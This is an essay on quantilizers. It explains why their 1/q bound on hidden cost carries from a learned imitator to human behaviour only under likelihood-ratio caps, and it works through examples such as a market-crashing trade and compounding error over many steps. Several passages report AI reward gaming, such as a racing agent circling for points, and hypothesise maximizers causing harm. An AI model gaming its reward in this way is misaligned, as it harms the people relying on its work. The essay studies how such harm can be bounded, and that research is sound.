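# Why a quantilizer's cost bound needs likelihood-ratio guarantees on imitation error

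## Quantilizers, human demonstrations and the learned imitator

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that starts from a probability distribution its designers trust (the "base distribution" over actions), ranks the actions by a utility function, and draws one at random from the best-scoring fraction q. At q = 0.1 it draws from the top tenth. At q = 1 it samples the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action.

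Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. Its main attraction is a guarantee that relying on a q-quantilizer costs, in expectation, at most 1/q times what relying on the base distribution would cost. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement, gives the example of a 0.01-quantilizer, for which the multiplier is 100. "Cost" here means any harm that the utility function leaves out, and the designers need not know what that harm is.

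The usual candidate for the base distribution is human behaviour. Nobody can write down its probabilities, so in practice a model trained on human demonstrations replaces it. The guarantee then holds relative to the model. Whether it also holds relative to the humans depends on how the model errs, because an error that is tiny by one measure can be infinite by another.

### What a maximizer does with an incomplete goal

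Taylor's motivating example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose utility function has no term for crashing the market. If the most profitable strategy causes a crash, the crash does not lower that strategy's ranking. Stuart Russell described the general mechanism in 2014, in a passage that Taylor et al. (2016) quote. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people care about. Real systems already do this on a small scale. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a reinforcement learner that played the racing game CoastRunners by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures selected for speed grew long legs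 and fell over.

Checking the score against ordinary behaviour will often miss the problem. Taylor's forum post *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory. Its output usually tracks how useful it is to its owner, but a factory with an extremely high output is likely to be quite bad for the owner. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong in the third output, and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the generator's normal output, reward and acceptability rise together because the third output is so rare. But a maximizer always picks the third output, which is the least acceptable.

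Put a quantilizer in the same position. At q = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution consists of the third output's whole 0.02 plus 0.08 from the first. Dividing by 0.1, the quantilizer gives the third output 20% of the time and the first 80%, for an average acceptability of 0.80. The unfiltered generator averages 0.74 and the maximizer 0.40. The bad output did become ten times as likely, which is the most that q = 0.1 permits, but it started out rare enough for that to be tolerable. (At q = 0.02 the top fraction contains nothing but the third output, and the quantilizer is exactly as bad as the maximizer.)

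Satisficing, an older idea, has the agent accept any plan that is good enough. Taylor et al. point out that an agent required to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence may first consider making as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the requirement. A quantilizer has some protection against this because it weighs a plan by how common it is under the base distribution, as well as by its score.

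Recent theory strengthens the case for some restraint of this kind. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. They contrast goals about outcomes with objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating human actions. A quantilizer combines the two, using imitation to propose actions and a goal about outcomes to choose among them.

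### Why human behaviour, and why a model of it

MIRI's announcement suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. Suppose an agent asked to reduce cancer rates considers increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live to develop cancer. An imperfect utility function might score that plan very highly, but hardly any human would attempt it, so it has little probability in the base distribution the quantilizer samples from.

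Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the reason for trusting demonstrations in particular. A teacher may forget to penalize some possible failure, but should remember to penalize the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures the teacher omits from the utility function should therefore be rare in the teacher's own behavior. This assumption about teachers can fail, but it is fairly modest. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes a close relative of quantilization, requires only that the humans avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they be trustworthy in every respect.

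The multiplier still matters, because a bound of 100 times the expected cost of ordinary human actions guarantees little if that cost is already high. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor et al. see the main problem with the proposal as finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from at random but whose top 1% of actions still solve the task.

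The term "the human distribution" also needs a definition. For one person in one exactly specified situation, a very good predictor might put nearly all the probability on a single action, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to select from. The distribution has to cover either many people or small changes in one person's circumstances, such as the order in which the options came to mind.

Even if that is settled, the probabilities are still unknown. Adam Jermyn starts from this problem in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). We do not know how to write the trusted distribution down explicitly, so the natural alternative is to train a generative model on the actions humans take. A large language model trained on human text is the obvious candidate.

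Carey tried a small version of this. He built three test environments in which the stated reward differs from the true one, collected human play, and trained small neural networks by behaviour cloning, which fits a model to predict the demonstrator's next action. In all three environments, a pure optimizer gamed the stated reward and did worse on the true one than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed plain imitation in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, but in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's procedure ranks the demonstrations first and clones only the best ones, so q = 0.01 leaves about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper runs for training. A system that first learns a model of everything humans do and then selects from that model avoids this shortage, but it also applies the selection to the model's mistakes.

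In such experiments, the quantilizer has access only to trajectories that humans sampled from the base distribution, not to the distribution itself. Carey lists this among the sources of error that may compromise the guarantee.

### H, M and Q

Three distributions need names.

- **H**, the human distribution, gives the true probabilities with which the humans in question would take each action in a given situation.
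- **M**, the imitator, is the learned model whose probabilities stand in for H.
- **Q**, the quantilizer's output, is the distribution of actions the agent takes when it selects from M.

The quantilizer sorts actions by utility and finds the cut-off above which M places a total probability of q. Each action above the cut-off gets probability M(a)/q, the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and actions below it get zero.

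Now write c for the cost function, an unknown and never negative measure of the harm an action does that the utility function leaves out. Taylor's theorem, applied to a quantilizer that selects from M, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_M[c]$$

for every such c. The designers wanted a different inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c],$$

or at least one with a multiplier not much larger than 1/q. The right-hand side of the second is the harm that people do in the ordinary course of things, and it was the reason for trusting the distribution in the first place. The right-hand side of the first is the harm the model would do if left to imitate. If M gives noticeable probability to something terrible that humans almost never do, the first inequality stays true and stops being reassuring.

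Cohen and colleagues identify the same gap in the standard method for training chatbots, which rewards a language model for good answers and penalizes it for straying from a "base policy" that has learned to predict human text. They stress that although the penalty keeps the trained model close to the base policy, this does not guarantee that the model is close to the humans.

### Three measures of imitation error

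Whether M is close to H depends on the measure of closeness. Three measures are common, and we can compute all of them for a case with two actions. Suppose humans take an ordinary action 99% of the time and a reckless one 1% of the time, while the imitator takes the reckless one 10% of the time.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions:

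$$\mathrm{TV}(H,M) = \max_S |H(S)-M(S)| = \tfrac12\sum_a |H(a)-M(a)|.$$

Here it is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. It would be the same if the humans were reckless and the imitator careful.

*Forward KL*, short for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the log ratio of the two probabilities over what humans do:

$$\mathrm{KL}(H\|M) = \sum_a H(a)\ln\frac{H(a)}{M(a)}.$$

For the two actions this is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Cohen and colleagues interpret KL as the evidence an observer expects to gain from watching actions without knowing whether a human or the imitator produced them. If a human produced them, forward KL is the average evidence per action in favour of the human, and 0.071 nats multiplies the observer's odds on the human by about 1.07.

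*Reverse KL* swaps the roles and averages over what the imitator does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(M\|H) = \sum_a M(a)\ln\frac{M(a)}{H(a)}.$$

With the same numbers, reverse KL is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.144, twice the forward figure. If the two distributions are swapped, so that humans are reckless 10% of the time and the imitator 1%, the two figures swap as well. Forward KL is more sensitive to actions the imitator gives too little probability, and reverse KL to actions it gives too much.

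If humans never take the reckless action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, forward KL is about 0.01 but reverse KL is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a similar case to prove that an agent can be arbitrarily close to a base policy, and the trusted humans arbitrarily close to it in forward KL, while the agent is infinitely far from the humans.

Ordinary training reduces forward KL. When a model learns from demonstrations by log loss, its loss on each action a in the data is −ln M(a). On average, this equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on H, which training cannot change, so lowering the loss lowers forward KL. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) considers a vehicle whose human drivers pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Forward KL heavily penalizes missing either route but has, in the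 paper's words, "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". A simple model that must cover both routes therefore also covers the space between them, where the tree is. Reverse KL makes the model settle on one side. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that one adversarial method, which trains the imitator against a second model, minimizes reverse KL.

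All three measures reduce a whole distribution to a single figure that does not show where the error lies. A total variation distance of 0.09 could mean that the imitator takes a common action 59% of the time when humans take it 50% of the time, a factor of 1.18, or it could mean the tenfold exaggeration of the reckless action above. The two errors may be about equally serious for an imitator that acts without any selection, but a quantilizer selects for particular actions, so it matters which ones the imitator exaggerates.

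*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, draws a parallel distinction for scoring rules. It shows that if a learned score is within ε of the true score for every available policy, then the policy that maximizes the learned score falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. A small error on tested examples doesn't guarantee this, because the error may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. Likewise, bounds on total variation or on either KL divergence don't bound the ratio of M to H at every action.

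### The running example

In the stock market example, one trade open to the agent earns more than any other and crashes the market. Human traders make it once in a million decisions, so its probability under H is 0.000001. The designers choose q = 0.01. The cost is 1 for the crash and 0 for everything else, so the expected cost equals the probability of a crash.

If the quantilizer could draw from H itself, the harmful trade would rank first, and selection would multiply its probability by 100, to 0.0001 per decision. The designers accepted this risk when they chose q.

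But the quantilizer draws from the learned imitator M. Suppose M has an imitation error of 0.01 in whichever measure the training method or its accompanying theorem provides, such as a total variation distance of 0.01 or a forward KL of 0.01 nats. Most practitioners would be very happy with that model. But the error is ten thousand times larger than the human probability of the one trade that matters, and nobody knows how much of the error falls on that trade. How probable can the crash become after selection?

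## The cost bound as a cap on every probability ratio

Taylor analyzed the case where the base distribution is exactly right. The crash then has a probability of at most 0.0001, because a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. The cost bound follows from this property alone. Taylor also proved the converse, that an agent which meets the bound for every possible cost function must have the property. The bound and the cap on ratios are therefore equivalent, so an imitator can preserve the bound only if it also limits the ratios.

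### Taylor's bound and its converse

Suppose the quantilizer selects from H itself. An action above the cut-off gets exactly H(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. The action at the cut-off takes whatever probability remains, so it needs a short check, which Carey supplies. The actions at or above the cut-off have a total probability of at least q under H. Divided by q, that total is at least 1, so the remainder for the cut-off action cannot exceed its own H(a)/q. Hence

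$$Q(a) \le \frac{H(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every } a.$$

Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a H(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c].$$

This step needs c to be non-negative, since a negative c(a) would turn the inequality round.

Conversely, if a distribution P over actions satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost function, then P(a\*) is at most H(a\*)/q for every action a\*, whatever method produced P. The cost function that is 1 at a\* and 0 everywhere else has expected value P(a\*) under P and H(a\*) under H, so the bound would fail for it if P(a\*) were greater than H(a\*)/q.

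The proof is short because it starts from a strong premise, that the bound holds for every cost function. The designers want this because they do not know what the harm is. All of it could come from the one action whose probability their agent inflates by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends on that action's probability ratio.

The worst case is an action that humans never take. If H(a\*) is zero, the cap is zero too, and Carey shows that an agent which gives such an action any probability can incur an unlimited hidden loss. This rules out some designs, such as an agent that chooses the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, as the forces on a robot's joints do, each action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so an agent that chooses one with certainty has an infinite ratio there.

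The caps also explain why a quantilizer is optimal under the cost bound. Expected utility is highest when each action, taken in order from best to worst, gets as much probability as its cap allows until the total reaches 1. Since each cap is H(a)/q, the total reaches 1 after the best-scoring fraction q of H, and the result is a quantilizer. Any other distribution within the caps gives probability to some action while a better one is still below its cap, and moving probability to the better action cannot lower expected utility. For the text generator with three outputs, at q = 0.1, the caps are 0.2 on the rare output and 4.9 on each of the others, so only the rare output's cap has any effect.

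Carey states the same result as a comparison with any rival strategy. If the largest ratio of the rival's probabilities to the demonstrations' is 1/q\*, then the q\*-quantilizer has at least as high an expected utility and at least as good a guarantee against hidden harm. A better trade-off therefore requires knowing something about the harm beyond its average under H.

The cost c can also be the amount by which the utility function overrates an action. Suppose the designers have checked their scores on ordinary human actions and found that the scores are too high by 0.001 on average, and never too low. Then a 0.01-quantilizer that selects from H chooses actions whose scores are too high by at most 0.1 on average. But the designers checked human actions, so the 0.001 average holds for an imitator only if the imitator takes the overrated actions about as rarely as people do.

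### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor had used the same ratio in an earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The post describes a hypothetical nanofactory that can build an object atom by atom from a configuration file. The system receives files for some real burritos and has to make similar ones. It learns a distribution b over configurations from these files and could simply print a sample from b.

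If the factory can print only some configurations, sampling from b restricted to the feasible set f can be dangerous. If every feasible configuration contains a hostile microscopic AI, the restricted distribution produces one with certainty, however unlikely that was under b. Taylor's learner is a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method that weighs all computable explanations of the data by their simplicity. Taylor remarks that it never gives any configuration probability zero, so restricting b to f always yields a proper distribution, and we could not tell from the mathematics that the only feasible burritos are deadly.

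Taylor's measure of the danger is the "bits of unnaturalness" of a distribution, the logarithm of its largest ratio to b. Restricting b to f multiplies the probability of every feasible configuration by the same factor, so here the measure reduces to

$$-\log_2 P_b(B \in f),$$

where B is a random burrito drawn from b, a formula that also appears in a follow-up post, *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*. If one natural burrito in eight is feasible, the restriction costs three bits. With k bits, the expected cost is at most 2^k times the cost under b. A quantilizer restricts its base to high-scoring actions in much the same way, and at q = 0.01 it uses up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

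The number of bits that is safe depends on how rare the harm is, which is usually unknown. Taylor suggests that a one-in-a-million burrito, which corresponds to about 20 bits, is unlikely to be dangerous. That is reasonable if lethal burritos are far rarer than one in a million. The same limit would be disastrous for the stock trader, because the crash has a probability of exactly one in a million under H, and 20 bits are enough to make it certain.

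Although a low score limits the danger, the measure also penalizes harmless novelty, so a high score is poor evidence of danger. Taylor concedes that any new method of making burritos will produce ones that were improbable before, and that the system could end up paralyzed. The follow-up post gives an example in which a distant gamma ray burst has raised carbon-14 levels in the food chain, so every training burrito is made from unusually radioactive ingredients. Burritos with normal radiation levels could then be very improbable under the learned generator, and a recipe for them would count as highly unnatural.

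In the burrito example, b is a learned distribution, and bits of unnaturalness relative to b don't measure the ratio between b's probabilities and those of real cooks. Suppose b gives a poisonous configuration a probability of 2^(−200), while real cooks never make it. The ratio is then infinite, even though the configuration is still too improbable to worry about after a few bits of selection. A strict ratio cap counts this as a total failure. That is a fair objection to the cap, and it is why some guarantees allow exceptions with small total probability.

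### Putting the imitator in place of the humans

Now let the quantilizer select from M, and suppose M has a ratio cap C, so that M(a) is at most C times H(a) for every action. Taylor's argument applies to M without change and gives Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q. Combining the two inequalities,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{M(a)}{q} \le \frac{C}{q}\,H(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{C}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c].$$

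With C = 2, the probability of a crash is at most 0.0002 per decision, twice the limit the designers accepted. Doubling q to 0.02 brings the multiplier back to 2/0.02 = 100, but the quantilizer then chooses from the top 2% of actions and loses some usefulness. This fix works only while C is smaller than the target multiplier. With C = 10,000 and a target of 100, q would have to be 100, but it cannot exceed 1. Even plain imitation, where q = 1, could then be 10,000 times as harmful as the humans.

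The proof works because ratio caps multiply. The logarithm of the largest ratio is called the Rényi divergence of order infinity. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) shows that its two-sided version, the larger of the divergences in the two directions, is a metric. It therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from Q to H is at most the distance from Q to M plus the distance from M to H. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the caps. Rényi divergences in general do not satisfy the triangle inequality, as *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out, and KL divergence is one of those that do not.

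The cost bound only requires a cap on the imitator-to-human probability ratio. M may give an action a thousandth of its human probability, or zero, without breaking the inequality. The human-to-imitator ratio affects whether the agent does anything useful.

A ratio cap is thus enough, but perhaps something weaker would do. To find out, fix a number C and require

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{C}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c]$$

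for every utility function and every non-negative cost function. Pick any set S of actions. Choose a utility function that ranks S above everything else, and a cost function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. If M(S) is less than q, the quantilizer takes all of S and multiplies its probability by 1/q. If M(S) is q or more, S fills the whole selected fraction and the quantilizer always acts from S. In both cases Q(S) = min(M(S), q)/q, while the expected cost under H is H(S). The requirement becomes

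$$\min(M(S),\,q) \le C\,H(S) \quad\text{for every set } S.$$

So the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient when the set of actions is countable. After selection, the probability Q(a) of any action a is at most 1 and at most M(a)/q, so the condition for the set {a} gives Q(a) ≤ (C/q)H(a).

The minimum makes the condition slightly weaker than a full ratio cap. Suppose M gives an everyday trade a probability of 0.5 when humans make it a quarter of the time. The ratio is 2, but the left-hand side is only 0.01, and any C of 0.04 or more satisfies the condition. For every action to which M gives less than q, the condition is exactly M(a) ≤ C·H(a). The burden therefore falls on rare actions, where a ratio can be enormous while the probabilities involved are minute. For the crash trade, with H = 0.000001 and q = 0.01, the numbers are:

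| Probability of the crash under M | Largest probability after selection | Smallest C that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.000002 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 10,000 |

If an imitator crashes the market in one of every hundred decisions, an opponent who chooses the quantilizer's utility function can make the crash certain. Doubling the imitator's error would not make the crash more likely, because it is already certain.

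Stating the condition for sets of actions also covers continuous actions, where every single action has probability zero. In the discrete case, this is no stricter than stating it for single actions, because the ratio for a set is a weighted average of its members' ratios and so cannot exceed the largest of them. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) states more generally that the largest ratio over sets equals the largest over points, ignoring any set of points with total probability zero.

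### When the utility or the cost is known

The necessity proof lets an opponent choose both the utility function and the cost function after seeing the imitator's mistakes. In practice, designers usually have one utility function. The quantilizer then picks actions only from the part of M at or above the cut-off. Errors elsewhere do no harm, so the ratio cap has to hold only within that part. For example, if M makes a clumsy, low-scoring trade a thousand times too likely, the quantilizer discards it.

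That condition is still demanding. Since M gives the slice a total probability of q, humans must give it at least q/C. Suppose the model's top 1% consists of trades that people make only once in 10,000 decisions. Then C is at least 100, however M divides the probability among those trades. A developer who trains one imitator for many tasks soon needs something close to the general condition, because each task selects a different slice.

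If instead the cost function is known and the utility function is not, individual ratios matter less. It is enough that

$$\sum_a M(a)\,c(a) \le C\sum_a H(a)\,c(a),$$

since the quantilizer then multiplies the left-hand side by at most 1/q. Imagine two different trades that crash the market, each with a human probability of 0.0000005. The imitator triples one and gets the other right. The largest ratio is 3, but the total probability of a crash has only doubled, so the multiplier for crashes is 200 and not 300. Designers who knew the whole cost function would simply subtract it from the utility function. The relaxation is more useful for a particular harm that they can recognize and count, as a check on one part of the guarantee.

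For a fixed cost c, a quantilizer's worst-case expected cost is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of c under the base distribution, a measure used in finance. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses an equivalent definition, the highest expected cost under any reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. When α equals q, these reweightings are the distributions that satisfy the quantilizer's caps. The quantilizer reaches the highest expected cost when its utility function happens to rank actions by how harmful they are. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average cost, as for a pure imitator, and as α approaches zero it tends to the largest possible cost, as for a maximizer.

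The 1/q bound is loose when costs are spread evenly. If every trade costs the same 0.001 in fees, the bound allows 0.1, but the worst 1% of trades still cost only 0.001 each. The crash has a probability far below 1%, so its CVaR is 0.0001 and the bound is exact. The full 1/q multiplier applies when the harm is rare and concentrated, which is also when an imitator's errors matter most.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes 1/α as a "perturbation budget" and notes that multiplicative changes can affect only events that already have some probability. This limit applies to a quantilizer's selection but not to an imitator's error. After training, M may give some probability to an action that no human ever takes, and then no finite budget is large enough to account for the difference.

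### Ratios over many steps

Most agents take many actions in a row, with each step depending on the ones before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its imitator-to-human ratio is the product of the step ratios:

$$\frac{M(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{H(a_1,\dots,a_T)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{M(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{H(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}.$$

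A cap of 1.01 per step sounds excellent. Over 1,000 steps it allows a ratio of 1.01^1000, about 21,000.

Suppose the crash now comes from a plan of 1,000 small trades, which human traders carry out in full once in a million attempts. If the steps are equally likely, each has a human probability of about 0.986, given the steps before it. An imitator that overestimates every step by one percentage point, at 0.996, gives the whole plan a probability of about 0.018. That exceeds q = 0.01, so a quantilizer that ranks complete plans and scores this one highest will choose it every time. To keep the cap for the whole sequence at 2, the cap per step would have to be about 1.0007.

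The same growth is also a problem in training language models, where researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself. According to *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), if the log ratio for each token lies between −L and L, the ratio for a sequence of T tokens can lie anywhere between e^(−LT) and e^(LT). The paper takes the T-th root of the product, which keeps the result between e^(−L) and e^L at any length. This is sensible for a training signal, but it doesn't help with the cost bound, because expected harm depends on the actual probability of the sequence and not on its T-th root. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, avoids whole-sequence ratios because their product can have a high variance. It corrects each token separately, which leaves an error that grows with the drift summed over the trajectory.

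A cap of 21,000 is a worst case, and an imitator may stay far below it. Overrating some sequences means underrating others, and many errors will cancel across steps. Chow and colleagues limit the total change over a whole trajectory instead of the change at each step. They prove that the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η equals the worst expected cost when an adversary may change the transition probabilities, as long as the product of the changes along any trajectory is at most η. If η is 100, the adversary could multiply the probabilities of two steps by 10 each, or of 1,000 steps by about 1.005 each. This kind of guarantee would serve a quantilizer well, but small errors at each step are not enough to provide it.

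Selection also compounds across repeated choices, even when the base distribution is perfect. MIRI mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, and Taylor gives an example with two games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as utility. The base distribution is uniform and q is 0.125. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from the top eighth, between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes the games jointly picks from the top eighth of all pairs, which are those with a sum of at least 1.5. Suppose all the cost lies in the small square where both numbers are at least 0.875. The separate quantilizers always pick a pair in that square, so their expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution, compared with 8 times for the joint quantilizer.

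With the extra risk, the separate quantilizers earn more on average, 1.875 against about 1.667 for the joint one. But to keep to the same total multiplier of 8, each must raise its q to about 0.354, which lowers their combined average to 1.646. The joint quantilizer therefore does slightly better under the same guarantee, as the optimality proof implies.

Imitation error widens the difference between the two arrangements. With q = 0.01 and a cap of 1.01 per step, quantilizing a two-step plan as a whole gives a multiplier of about 102, while quantilizing each step separately gives about 10,200.

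Selecting separately in each game is acceptable if the total cost is the sum of the costs of each game. Each game's expected cost then rises by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the total. More generally, if the cost adds up penalties for the individual states an agent passes through, the relevant ratio is how often the agent visits each state compared with a human. This can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio for whole trajectories.

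Harm does not always add up like this, however. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, each decision was still at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. An additive analysis would therefore put the cost at no more than double, but the probability ratio for the whole sequence can reach 2^1,000,000. The scenario is contrived, and Taylor does not expect independent quantilization to produce it, but it shows that bounds on single decisions cannot rule out harms that depend on the whole sequence.

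A milder version concerns the burritos. Many draws from a restricted distribution may reveal most of the restriction, which *Learning a concept using only positive examples* warns could contain dangerous messages. The post suggests measuring not only how unnatural each burrito is but also how unnatural the recipe is, using a distribution over recipes. The arithmetic supports this. If ordinary cooks would adopt a given recipe one time in a hundred and then stick to it, any run of burritos is at most 100 times as likely under that recipe as in ordinary cooking, however long the run.

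### Butterfly effects

Even a perfect imitator, with C = 1, gives a guarantee only as good as the human's own expected cost, which may be very large. Taylor observes that making a single burrito could plausibly change the course of history for the worse. People can ordinarily ignore this risk because the burrito is about as likely to change history for the better, but the cost function counts only the harm. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove every burrito with good long-run effects and keep the rest.

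Suppose each human action has a hidden long-run effect of +B or −B with equal probability. The average effect is zero, but the expected cost, which excludes benefits, is B/2. At q = 0.5, the bound allows an expected cost of B, which is the worst possible outcome in this example. A quantilizer reaches it if its utility function happens to favour the harmful half of the actions.

A comment on the burrito post makes the same point about utility, saying there is no limit to how much worse a quantilizer can do than an agent acting at random. Carey later proved a version of this. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, every strategy except exact imitation of the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly, even when the demonstrations are harmless on average. This is a bigger problem for learned imitators than for quantilizers, because even a model with a ratio cap of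 1.0001 is not an exact copy, so the result leaves it with no guarantee even before any selection.

The bound returns if hidden benefits have a limit. Let g be the most that any hidden benefit can be worth, and let k be the largest average hidden loss, net of benefits, that human actions might cause. Carey's extension of Taylor's theorem then limits the quantilizer's expected hidden loss to

$$\frac{k + (1-q)\,g}{q}.$$

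If a crash has a cost of 1, k = 0.000001 and q = 0.01, the limit with no hidden benefits is 0.0001. If g is 0.001, a thousandth of the harm of a crash, the limit rises to about 0.099. Small hidden benefits can offset much larger hidden harms in the human average, and selection may remove those benefits.

How serious this is depends on what the agent can predict. If its scores carry no information about long-run effects, selection keeps good and bad effects in roughly equal proportion, and they still cancel out. Taylor worries about a system capable enough to tell the good effects from the bad, and the post suggests looking for limits on how far a bounded computation can exploit such effects. Another comment proposes a test in which the system predicts the future with and without a given burrito. A large difference for a few burritos would identify the dangerous ones, while a large difference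 for many would suggest that the system can trace butterfly effects.

The objection is strongest against a bound on all harm. Taylor's bound also holds for each cost function separately, including one that counts only market crashes within the week. For that function, the human average is one in a million regardless of the trades' other long-term effects, and an imitator with a ratio cap of 2 limits the quantilizer's risk of a crash to at most 0.0002 per decision.

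## Behaviour cloning with small average error

Ordinary training does not produce an imitator with a ratio cap. The usual method is still behaviour cloning with log loss, described in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. The theory of this method has improved a great deal since 2024, but it bounds the average error over everything humans do.

### From counting mistakes to log loss

Early results bounded an imitator's cost using how often it made mistakes. Suppose an imitator disagrees with an expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates an earlier theorem that the imitator's total expected cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first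 mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it may lead to a situation that no demonstration covered, where the imitator may go wrong at each of the up to T steps that remain. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the largest possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing.

In their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the imitator acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator reached, and the answers are added to the training data. This process is then repeated. If the expert can recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the excess falls to roughly uTε.

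Counting disagreements makes sense only for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If a trader facing the same situation buys half the time and sells half the time, even a perfect copy will disagree with a new decision by the trader half the time.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, handle random experts by comparing whole distributions over trajectories, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions. Training chooses, from a class Π of candidate policies, the one that gives the demonstrations the lowest log loss. (A policy assigns probabilities to actions in each situation.) The error measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

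$$D^2(H,M) = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{H(a)}-\sqrt{M(a)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. Here a can stand for a single action or a whole trajectory. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n demonstrations,

$$D^2(H,M) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the bound. With a trillion candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 6,450 demonstrations bring it down to 0.01.

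The result assumes that the demonstrations are independent trajectories drawn from H, that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, and that H itself belongs to Π (realizability). For an infinite class, a count of representative policies replaces |Π|. Such counts can be very pessimistic for neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula, applied naively, requires more than two trillion demonstrations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use similar counts in *The Coverage Principle* and acknowledge that these are conservative by modern standards.

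The bound does not depend on the length of the trajectory, which is a real advance because small ratios at each step can multiply quickly. The plan of 1,000 small trades counts as one trajectory, and its guarantee is as good as the guarantee for a single trade, provided that longer tasks do not need a larger class of policies. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall in reward did not grow as episodes lengthened from 50 steps to several hundred. It did grow in a language task where the model had to close sequences of brackets, because longer sequences needed a more complex policy. All these experiments measured average reward, which an event with a probability of one in a million hardly affects.

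### Where the assumptions fail

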